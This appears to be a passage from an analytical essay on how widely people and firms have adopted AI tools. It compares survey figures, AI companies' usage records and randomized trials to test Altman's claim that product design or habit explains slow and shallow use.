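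Company executives give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. They asked which AI technologies each business was using, from a list that included text generation, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. About 69% of firms used at least one, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Only the British panel had been asked this before, and the share of firms using AI there had risen from 61% to 71% in about nine months.

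The same executives said how much they used AI themselves in a typical working week:

- 28% did not use it
- 41% used it for up to an hour
- 24% used it for one to five hours
- 7% used it for more than five hours

The average was about 1.5 hours. The respondents are mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, who can generally choose their own tools and tell their staff which to use. Around nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and about as many said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee.

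*Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper on a December 2025 survey of Canadian business leaders, also found that personal use of AI was widespread but its use in firms' operations was still limited.

### Why the figures disagree

These surveys ask about different things, so some of them seem to contradict each other. The table lists the main ones by the rate they found. It includes a second calculation that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) made from the Census survey, giving more weight to firms with more employees.

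| Source and date | Whose use | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, Dec 2025–May 2026 | US firms, each counted once | Any business function, past two weeks | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US firms, weighted by employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 32% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms with 10+ employees | At least one AI technology | 35% |
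| FRED Blog, Q2 2026 | Employed US adults, 18–64 | Generative AI for work, past week | 39% |
| Bick and colleagues, Q2 2026 | Employed US adults, 18–64 | Generative AI for work, no period given | 45% |
| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | US adults | Ever use chatbots | 49% |
| Gallup, in Semafor, Q2 2026 | US workers | AI at work, at least a few times a year | 52% |
| Bick and colleagues, Q2 2026 | US adults, 18–64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
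| Yotzov and colleagues, Nov 2025 | US firms, weighted by employees | Any of several AI technologies, currently | 78% |

In the Real-Time Population Survey, the rate of generative AI use at work falls only from 45% to 39% when the question is limited to the past week, so most people who say they use it for their job have done so recently. Gallup has a looser threshold, counting workers as users if they use AI at least a few times a year, and more than two in five of those users use it less often than a few times a week.

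Whether a survey counts AI use outside work makes a bigger difference. Counting it raises the rate in the Real-Time Population Survey from 45% to 62%, although the 62% also includes people without jobs. Pew also counts use anywhere but finds a rate of 49%. Its survey asks only about chatbots and includes people over 65, the age group with the least daily use.

Weighting firms by their number of employees can greatly change the adoption rate for businesses. Suppose that 90 firms have 10 workers each, 10 firms have 500 each, and only the 10 large firms use AI. The adoption rate is 10% if each firm counts equally. But the large firms employ 5,000 of the 5,900 workers, so about 85% of workers are in a firm that uses AI. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as "AI adoption by business".

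The 85% is still not the share of workers who use AI. If one in five workers at the large firms uses it, that is 1,000 people, or 17% of all workers. Suppose one in five at the small firms also uses a chatbot at work on their own phone, without telling the boss. That adds 180 people and raises the share of workers using AI to 20%, but a survey of the firms would still show 10%.

In the real Census data, weighting raises the rate from 18% to 32%. Yotzov and colleagues also weight their US figure of 78%, so weighting cannot explain the gap between the two surveys. Part of the reason is probably that Yotzov and colleagues give respondents a list of technologies. An executive who would not think of a warehouse robot or an image-processing system as "using AI" may tick the box when it is on the list. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used at least one listed technology, but 41% used language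 models to generate text.

But the list does not explain the gap between the two British surveys. The ONS covers nearly the same technologies as Yotzov's team and finds about half the rate, 35% against 71%. The ONS rate is only 49% even among firms with 250 or more employees, so weighting could not close the gap either, unless the very largest firms are far ahead of the rest. The remaining explanations are mainly who answers and which firms agree to take part. The ONS suggests that higher estimates reflect a broad view from the top of the firm, while lower ones capture direct use by workers or particular parts of the business. An executive may know of a trial in one department that nobody would mention on an official form. Firms with modern management may also be more willing to join a central bank's panel, which would make 71% too high for British business in general.

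Employees also use AI without their firms knowing, or without the firms counting it. In the ONS figures, 55% of working people use AI for work or education, compared with 35% of firms. Some of that gap exists because the figure for workers includes education and the self-employed, and some because large firms have more workers each. Gallup's figures avoid the problem of firm size because employees answer both questions. In early 2026, 50% of workers used AI and 41% said their organization had adopted it. By the spring, the shares were 52% and 47%. According to HR Dive, Gallup concluded from its 2025 data that some employees were using personal AI tools, or using AI without knowing their employer's plans for it. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because employers are officially adopting what their staff were already using.

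A trend within one survey is more useful for assessing Altman's claim than a comparison between surveys, because a survey that keeps the same question will usually overcount or miss much the same things each time.

### How fast adoption is growing

AI use is rising in most of the surveys and shows little sign of slowing. In the Real-Time Population Survey, overall use rose in each of the seven quarters after the first, by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. The latest rise, in the spring of 2026, was as large as any. In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers using AI rose 12 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, after rising 19 points over the previous two years. Among British firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI almost tripled in less than three years.

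According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of American users of generative AI use it every week. With an adoption rate of 62%, that makes about 56% of working-age Americans weekly users. Altman's missed forecast of 30% was for ChatGPT alone and for the whole world, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But the high US figure suggests that his miss is weak evidence about adoption in the United States.

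Like Altman, American businesses once overestimated how quickly AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers to the Census survey implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed. Their forecasts have since been more accurate. The Federal Reserve found that around 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Late in 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

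Since the start of 2025, American firms have adopted AI about as fast as they said they would. This is evidence against the idea that unexpected inertia is holding them up, at least as measured by the adoption rate. But it is a modest test, because a firm can meet its own forecast by using AI for anything once in two weeks, and Altman had expected upheaval in the software business.

Executives do not expect the adoption rate to grow much more. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 75% expected their firms to be using some kind of AI in the next three years, only six percentage points more than already did. Between May and July 2026, executives in seven countries answered a newer round of these questions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from no AI to some, and that in most of the countries firms forecast a fall in their use of generative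 AI. The forecast fall might reflect disappointment, or it might be an effect of the questionnaire, if people tick more boxes for what they use now than for what they can imagine using in three years.

Yet in the earlier round, the executives estimated that AI had raised productivity at their firms by an average of about 0.3% over the previous three years, and predicted a 1.4% increase over the next three. Only a few firms have yet to start using AI, so most of that increase would have to come from firms that already use it and expect to use it more, or better. The executives may be as overconfident about this as firms were about adoption in 2023. But their view is close to Altman's, since he also thinks the large changes are still ahead and depend on how people work with the tools they have.

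None of these surveys shows the kind of jump that Altman's iPhone comparison predicts once the right product comes out. But by his account that product doesn't exist yet, so a steady climb is consistent with both his explanation based on product design and the one based on habit.

### Occasional use and daily use

Daily use of AI at work has grown faster than use overall. In Gallup's figures, 19% of workers who used AI in 2023 used it daily, and by the spring of 2026 that share had risen to 29%. People who start using AI at work seem to use it more often over time, as Altman told Cowen they would, but after three years most still do not use it daily.

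The surveys differ on how many people use AI daily. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users, or 24% of all adults, use chatbots daily. In the Stanford comparison, a quarter of generative AI users, or about 15% of working-age adults, use it daily. Different wording may explain some of the gap. Someone who uses ChatGPT from Monday to Friday might choose "about once a day" on Pew's form, but would have to say no if asked whether they used it every single day.

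Few British companies use AI heavily. According to the ONS, only 10% of the firms with ten or more employees that use AI use it extensively. That is about 3.5% of all firms of that size. Among firms that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. A consultant who works alone can move the whole business onto AI much faster than a bank can. The average number of AI technologies per firm using them has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023, although a firm could deepen its use of a single technology without changing that number.

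Surveys differ by a factor of four on how many American firms use AI, but they broadly agree that it has a part in only a few percent of the average person's work. In the surveys that Yotzov and colleagues used to check their results for executives, American employees reported using AI at work for an average of 1.8 hours a week in December 2025, and British employees about two hours. In the Real-Time Population Survey, generative AI assisted 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog, which is about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

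The share of hours with AI assistance grew from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little under two years, mostly because of new users. The share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period. The FRED Blog concludes from the growth in hours that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily", but a rough estimate from dividing the hours by the users shows only a small increase. AI assisted about 15% of the average weekly user's hours at the start and 16% at the end. The time that AI saved was just under 6% of that user's hours both times.

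By this measure, adoption has spread quickly, but depth of use has hardly changed. The average could hide increasing depth among people who have used AI for years if newcomers start with a few light tasks and pull it down. Tracking the same people over time would settle this, but these averages don't do that.

The pattern is similar across occupations and tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations, and fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

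This supports the most plausible reading of Altman's remarks, that a great many people use AI but few have changed how they work. The surveys do not show whether the rest have been slow to change, because a worker whose job is mainly lifting, driving or talking to patients may already use AI for everything it can usefully do there.

### What people cannot report accurately

People need only remember and answer honestly to say whether they use AI, but they have to guess how much time it saves them. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the Real-Time Population Survey asks people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Someone who remembers that AI drafted a report in five minutes but forgets the half hour spent correcting it will overestimate the time saved. The FRED Blog calls these measurements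 inherently approximate.

The answer options also hide the heaviest users. The top option for time saved is more than four hours a week, so someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves twenty. Yotzov's team had the same problem with their executives. To get their average of 1.5 hours, they counted everyone who used AI for more than five hours a week as using it for 7.5. If that group, 7% of the executives, really averaged 20 hours, the overall average would be about 2.3 hours. Surveys like these describe the typical person well, but they could easily miss a small group who had reorganized their whole working day around AI.

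People may also use AI without knowing it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that answers about generative AI may leave out AI built into other tools, such as spell checkers and autocomplete. If a shopkeeper's accounting software begins sorting receipts with a language model, the shopkeeper's work has changed, but they may answer a survey the same way as before. This matters for Altman's claim because AI inside familiar software requires little change in behavior, so surveys would tend to miss the kind of adoption that habit slows least.

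Agent use is also hard to measure with questions about frequency and hours, which suit chatbots because people use those by typing. An agent may work for an afternoon after two minutes of instruction. Someone who gives an agent a large job every Friday is an infrequent user on Gallup's scale, though much of their work might depend on it. Similarly, if Codex cleared Altman's inbox while he slept, he could truthfully report spending hardly any of his working week using AI.

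## Usage and spending records

AI companies keep logs of how customers use their products and records of how much those customers pay. These are more exact than survey answers, but each company has data only on its own customers and chooses which numbers to publish.

### ChatGPT's users and subscribers

On 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. That was 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

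In October 2025, Altman forecast that "maybe 30%" of the world would use ChatGPT each week a year later. The actual share was just under 15%, about half his forecast, though it had grown by roughly 50% in a year.

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, and Fry's numbers imply about a billion at the start of September. ChatGPT therefore took about six months to add 100 million users, then added 200 million in the next two months. Altman's conversation with Senra came out at the end of the slower period. Students going back to school may explain part of the faster growth afterward.

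OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats. The company had announced 50 million subscribers in February, but that figure left out business plans, according to Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the number left out at more than 9 million paying business users. With them included, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or about 70%. The share of weekly users who pay rose from roughly one in 15 to one in 12.

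Payment is a stricter test of changed behavior than free use, because people tend to cancel what they don't need, but it is still a poor measure. An employer pays for a business seat whether or not anyone uses it, and many heavy users can't afford a subscription. A student who studies with the free version every evening may have changed more than a manager with a company seat. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and their number has doubled since January, but OpenAI's managing director there described turning use into subscriptions as a challenge, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

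In its published usage data, OpenAI counts anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days as active, even if they only asked one question about a recipe. The total leaves out people who use only a rival such as Gemini or Claude, and it may count someone with both a work account and a personal one twice.

### What people do with it

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and others, is the baseline for what people do with ChatGPT. It used automated systems to classify messages. Tech.co's summary, *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, reports that in mid-2025, 73% of use had nothing to do with work and 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 messages per person a week, or fewer than four a day.

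OpenAI now updates these data under the name Signals. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task. Outside work, they mostly ask it for information. Among users who told OpenAI their age, people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country, and in France and Czechia their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Older users have had longer to form other habits, so this is mild evidence against the idea that old habits keep people from using ChatGPT.

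Signals leaves out company accounts and Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that it therefore probably understates business and technical use.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also tracks a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. In the surveys, the influx of new users may therefore be hiding some deepening of use among existing ones.

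The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the count of tasks is cumulative and can never fall. Someone who asks for one poem in March and never again has still added a kind of task. Only accounts opened by the end of November could reach the six-month mark before the data ended on 31 May. OpenAI excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and did not state whether those who quit later stay in the average as zeros. If the average leaves them out, some of the rise occurs only because the keenest users remained. ChatGPT also improved during those months, so the increase could come from a better product as well as a growing habit.

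### The capability overhang

Early in 2026, OpenAI tried to measure the capability overhang by counting tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and generates. A model generates reasoning tokens while working out its answer, and harder questions usually take more of them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that the typical power user consumes seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user. Power users are the top 5% of users by intensity of use, according to the Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice.

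A gap like this appears whenever someone compares the heaviest users with typical ones. The top 5% of a library's borrowers take home many times as many books as the typical borrower, which doesn't show that the rest are failing to use the library. To show that typical users are missing something, OpenAI would need to know what those users were trying to do and whether more reasoning would have helped.

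OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* compares more than 70 countries and finds that reasoning use per person is three times as high in some as in others, and that income alone does not explain the difference. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates heavier use of reasoning with higher productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most if everyone used more.

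The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks the idea of a gap lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that clearly meets its customers' needs. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed people's lives if they use it a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. Evans made this argument in February, six months before Altman called the problem "mostly a product failure".

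Evans also describes OpenAI's advertising business as partly a way to fund access to its most powerful and expensive models for the 90% or more of users who don't pay. If those users have had weaker models, part of the sevenfold gap reflects the models OpenAI gives them rather than their own choices.

Older figures on company accounts avoid that problem because these users already had the tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* reports that in 2025, 19% of monthly ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried its data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. Some of those who hadn't tried data analysis may have had no data to analyze. And more than 80% of users had tried each feature, so most knew what the product could do.

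### Companies with the same models

ChatGPT Enterprise is the version that large organizations buy and manage centrally. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that its total output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that already had the product in June 2025, output grew almost fourfold. For every unit of output in June 2025, these organizations added about 3 units and new customers added about 3, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using the product more.

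Total output is an imperfect measure of work done because it also rises when a model writes longer answers, even if nobody changes how they work. But a fourfold rise in nine months would be unlikely if customers had bought the product and kept working as before. The data exclude employees' personal accounts and all rival products. American public companies that had bought the product were also larger and spent more on research than those that had not, so they are a poor guide to a typical small business.

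The spread around the average is also growing. OpenAI ranks its business customers each month by output per active user and compares the top tenth with the middle tenth. According to its *Enterprise signals*, the top group generated 2.6 times as much per user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much in June. The June gap was 5.3 times in manufacturing and 11.7 times in information and technology. OpenAI stresses that both groups have the same models, which would mean the difference comes from how companies use them.

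Some of the widening probably comes from how usage is measured. An agent working through a long task generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so a company whose engineers adopt agents will rise sharply in the ranking, whatever the value of their work. The top firms in June also may not be the same ones as in January. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, defined the gap differently and put it at 3.5 times. The number of messages explained only 36% of that gap, so heavy users evidently make larger requests as well as more of them.

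Output per user at typical firms grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 in a year, depending on the industry. OpenAI calls this growth "relatively modest", and these firms are falling behind the leaders.

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after a company adopts ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career employees send 13 more messages a week than executives. The junior employees may have fewer old routines to give up, or they may do more of the drafting and summarizing work that chatbots do well.

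### Who hands work to Codex

Altman's example was his failure to hand his inbox to an agent, and judging by OpenAI's logs, many other people seem not to have handed work to agents either. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the beginning of June 2026, according to *OpenAI Launches New Codex Tools For Non-Developers* (Nayar, 2026). ChatGPT had at least 900 million, or about 180 for every Codex user.

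*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's logs to compare people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI staff. The figures below cover periods ending around 11 June. A "skill" is a saved set of instructions that a user can reuse for a task.

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
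| Codex's share of output from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows are consistent because a few people using agents can produce most of the output. If nine of ten colleagues each get one page a day from a chatbot and the tenth has an agent that produces 16, the agent accounts for 64% of the pages, although only one of the ten uses it. A reader who saw only the share of output could easily think that most office workers had switched to agents. The same difference appears within professions. Codex produces 88.3% of the total output of engineers on business accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's output. For legal staff, the two figures are 17.6% and 1.9%.

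Use has grown quickly from this low base, with weekly users increasing more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active users on business accounts who use Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17%.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers has grown 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on business accounts since August 2025. These multiples mean little without the starting numbers, which OpenAI did not publish alongside them. A department that goes from one user to 100, for example, has grown 100-fold. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* reports that knowledge workers outside software make up about 20% of Codex users, and people using it for personal purposes a little over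 5%. Out of 5 million users, the two groups total about 1.25 million people, or less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

People who do use Codex are giving it bigger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled users made at least one request that month estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The direction is clear, although the measure requires only one such request a month, the sample covered only people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and a request for eight hours of work doesn't show that the agent completed it.

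OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The company ran training sessions during this period, and the product was improving. People with no background in programming changed their main AI tool within weeks, but the figures don't measure how much of their other work they still did by hand, as Altman did with his email. They also had unlimited use of Codex, colleagues who could help, and an employer that sells the product.

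Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on a model's capability, use would look similar wherever people had the same model. They attribute the differences to circumstances such as access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and whether anyone has time to check the results. That reasoning rules out capability as the only explanation, but several of these obstacles remain possible explanations alongside habit.

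The Next Web objects that every statistic in the paper comes from OpenAI, which profits if agents look unstoppable. Three of the six authors work only for OpenAI, one works for both OpenAI and a university, and two are professors who did the work as paid contractors. The objection is strongest for the multiples and the share of output. OpenAI has no obvious reason to understate the share of personal users who have tried Codex, so "under 1%" is probably the most trustworthy number in the paper.

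### What people delegate to Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and the programming agent Claude Code, regularly publishes a study called the Economic Index. Automated classifiers sort a sample of conversations by task and by how much of the work the user hands to Claude. A conversation counts as automated if the user tells Claude to do something and adds little else, and as augmented if the two work back and forth or the user is trying to learn.

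Programming was the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19% in three months as people found other uses. In the January edition, Anthropic classed just over half of chatbot conversations as augmented, but automation was the norm where businesses had connected Claude to their own software.

Anthropic compares countries by their use of Claude relative to their working-age population. The United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea have the most total use. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in September 2025 that people in countries with more use per person delegated fewer complete tasks to Claude, even after adjusting for differences in the tasks they do. A low rate of delegation does not always mean that people are timid, since working closely with Claude on a hard problem can also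 be deep use.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) is relevant to Altman's claim that the technology is ready and the product is missing. When people use the chatbot or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to write a blog post, the median conversation takes 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post has one human instruction. Claude Code usually runs on a stronger model, so the report also compares sessions that used the same model, Sonnet. Users still left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

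People delegate more in Claude Code than in the chatbot even when the model is the same, as one would expect from Altman's iPhone comparison. But they chose the product themselves, opening Claude Code when they wanted to hand over a whole job and the chatbot when they wanted to think aloud. This evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had assigned people to one or the other.

Experience also seems to help. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that long-standing users attempt higher-value tasks and succeed more often, and attributes this to habits they have built up. Another possible explanation is that people who got poor results gave up, so those who remained were the ones who had succeeded.

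The index misses anyone who uses another company's AI, and Claude's users are an unusual group. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of respondents were women.

Use is far heavier inside Anthropic, as it is at OpenAI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. People there have changed how they work, and the limit they have run into is how fast they can check the results, rather than reluctance.

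### Muse, Dots and continued use

On 21 October, two months after the podcast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). This looked like a sudden change in public behavior. The figure is between 2% and 3% of the two countries' population, and twice the number of people who used Codex each week worldwide in June.

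Opening a Muse account shows curiosity, whereas Codex's figure counts people who used it in a given week. Evidence of changed behavior would be the share of Muse account holders who still give it a job each week three months later, and whether they used to do that job by hand. The account total covers only the first six weeks, so it cannot provide that evidence.

The share of weekly Codex users who ran a skill, a stored set of instructions for a task, rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. This is slight evidence of lasting use, because someone who saves instructions for a task presumably means to do it again. But some skills come preinstalled, so a person can use one without having formed a routine.

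OpenAI's competitor to Meta's Muse is Dots, an always-on agent. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, without waiting for an instruction. OpenAI launched it in September for its more expensive plans and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, which is too recent for any record of whether people keep it.

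Dots could be a good test of Altman's two explanations. With Codex, people have to remember to hand over each chore, and they usually do it the old way instead. An agent that starts by itself removes the need to remember, so if use of Dots climbs quickly, the earlier problem was at least partly the design. Use will be harder to measure, however, because an agent that sorts an inbox every night will appear active in OpenAI's logs even if its owner still reads every message.

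### Slow or shallow

The records suggest that people have adopted chatbots quickly but that most use is shallow. ChatGPT has gained half a billion weekly users since mid-2025, when the average user sent fewer than four messages a day. Use is deepening, at least among business customers, but far more among the heaviest users than among typical ones.

Agents are different, because most people outside the AI companies have not started using them. Adoption is low but rising very quickly, so "slow" is a poor description, and "shallow" fits only the occasional users. Altman's remarks about people straddling two worlds fit early users of agents better than they fit the other billion people, who don't use agents yet.

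AI companies can benefit from reporting either heavy or shallow use. Before a share sale, OpenAI has every reason to publicize large totals and steep growth, but a wide gap between heavy and typical users also helps it sell, since the gap implies that most customers should be buying more. Chatterji and colleagues' study used a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers to limit what it disclosed about the business. Outsiders still can't see how many people try an agent once and never return, which would be the most useful number for judging Altman's claim.

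## Experiments on whether people change what they do

Usage records cannot settle why people use AI, because the people in them chose their own tools. Someone may answer email with an AI assistant every day because the assistant is good, because their boss insists or because they enjoy new software, and the log looks the same in all three cases. In an experiment, researchers instead give a tool to people picked at random and leave a similar group without it. If the groups later behave differently, the cause is either the tool or chance.

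Habit is particularly hard to identify from usage counts, because other obstacles also leave routines unchanged. Researchers can test for those obstacles by removing them one at a time. Workers who start using AI once they learn how much time it saves lacked information, and those who start once their employer allows it lacked permission. If neither change has an effect, habit becomes a likelier explanation, provided the tool suits the work.

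### Copilot at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs that many people already have open all day, including Outlook, Teams and Word. Microsoft ran the trial at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited 7,137 workers, gave Copilot to a random half and agreed to keep that division for six months. They did not require anyone to use it. The researchers used records generated by the software, such as hours spent on email, and could not see what anyone wrote.

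Over 90% of the workers with a license used Copilot at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% when they first got access, then settled at just under 40% after about three months. This pattern looks more like curiosity wearing off, because use should have climbed as people got familiar with the tool if habit were the main obstacle. However, some firms also held training sessions at the start, which would have raised the early figure.

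Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. In the November 2025 version of the study, Copilot cut this by an average of 1.4 hours among everyone who received a license, including people who didn't use it, and by about two hours among those who did. The second figure follows from the first. An average saving of 1.4 hours across ten people is 14 hours in total, or two hours each for the users if only seven of the ten used Copilot.

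A May 2025 version gave a saving of 3.6 hours, but for a narrower group, people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. These users replied to about as many email conversations as before, and no more slowly. They also did their email in fewer sittings, which gave them almost four more hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour.

Altman gave his inbox as an example of a habit that is hard to change, yet email is where these office workers changed most, and within the first month. They had an advantage over him because Copilot is built into the email program they already use. They also made a smaller change than the one he wanted to make. Saving two hours still left the average worker with nearly ten hours of email a week, so they were getting through the inbox faster rather than handing it over to AI.

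Copilot hardly changed how long workers spent in meetings, even though they used it more in Teams than in any other program. In the May version, their meeting time rose by about five minutes a week, a difference small enough to be chance. Dillon and colleagues think this is because shortening a meeting takes coordination, whereas a person can deal with email faster on their own. Workers with Copilot were also slightly more likely to arrive late at meetings or leave early, which supports this explanation because it is one of the few things about a meeting that an individual can decide alone.

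If coordination is the obstacle, people whose colleagues also have Copilot should change more. The researchers compared workers who had an above-average share of close colleagues on Copilot with those who had a below-average share, and found no significant difference. But even in the above-average group, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had it, which may be too few to change how a team runs its meetings. The average could also hide changes in opposite directions. A companion report on the same trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose. Some teams may have met more because Copilot's summaries made meetings more useful.

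Copilot use varied widely by employer. Workers used it in 6% of weeks on average at the firm with the least use, and in 75% at the firm with the most. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the amount of email, meeting and document work they had done before the trial explained about 12%. Differences in training or management could account for the gap between firms, but the researchers observed neither, and workers were not randomly assigned to firms.

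The firms wanted early access to Copilot, so they were probably keener than most. The tool was also new and less capable than later versions. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the study's four authors, though random assignment and automatic records leave less room for bias than a customer survey would.

### Information and permission

Altman told Senra that his field had explained the benefits of AI badly. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested whether a better explanation would help. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, they surveyed 18,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024, in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could plausibly save time. A randomly chosen group saw experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT would save on the tasks in their own jobs.

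The estimates changed what workers believed about ChatGPT and what they said they would do with it, but had little effect on how many went on to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that even among surveyed workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it in the next two weeks.

This is good evidence that a short message about time savings is not enough to change what people do. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of explanation, since a number in a questionnaire is much less persuasive than watching a colleague finish a familiar report in ten minutes. The workers mostly named restrictions at work and a need for training as the barriers, and the message removed neither.

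Permission to use AI seems to have a larger effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers let a random group of students use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. This raised the share of students using AI by 66 percentage points according to account activity, and by 61 points according to the students' own reports. The most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept. Of the students with accounts, 56% did this, and 29% had ChatGPT draft a response.

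Among students with permission to use AI, those who expected larger benefits from it were not significantly more likely to use it. Those who considered themselves good at using AI were more likely to use it, at least before the researchers adjusted for other differences. These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly vary students' confidence, but they are consistent with the Danish result that believing in the benefits does little by itself to increase use.

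The 66-point figure overstates what permission would achieve in an office. The students got permission and an account together, and the comparison group had neither, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The students also had coursework that ChatGPT could obviously help with, whereas a bank clerk whose employer lifts a ban on chatbots first has to find a use for one.

### Encouragement and orders at work

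*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a second Danish study, linked surveys of chatbot use to employment records for workers in occupations such as journalism, teaching, office work and software development. A 2025 version reported that the adoption rate for a typical worker was 47% without encouragement from the employer and 83% with it. The gap in adoption between men and women was 11.9 percentage points without encouragement and 5 points with it.

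This second finding is observational, unlike the test of information. Employers decided whether to encourage chatbot use, and those with the work best suited to chatbots or the most enthusiastic staff were presumably more likely to do so. Some of the 36-point difference would therefore exist without any encouragement. A trial would have to choose at random which firms, or which departments within a firm, encourage chatbot use.

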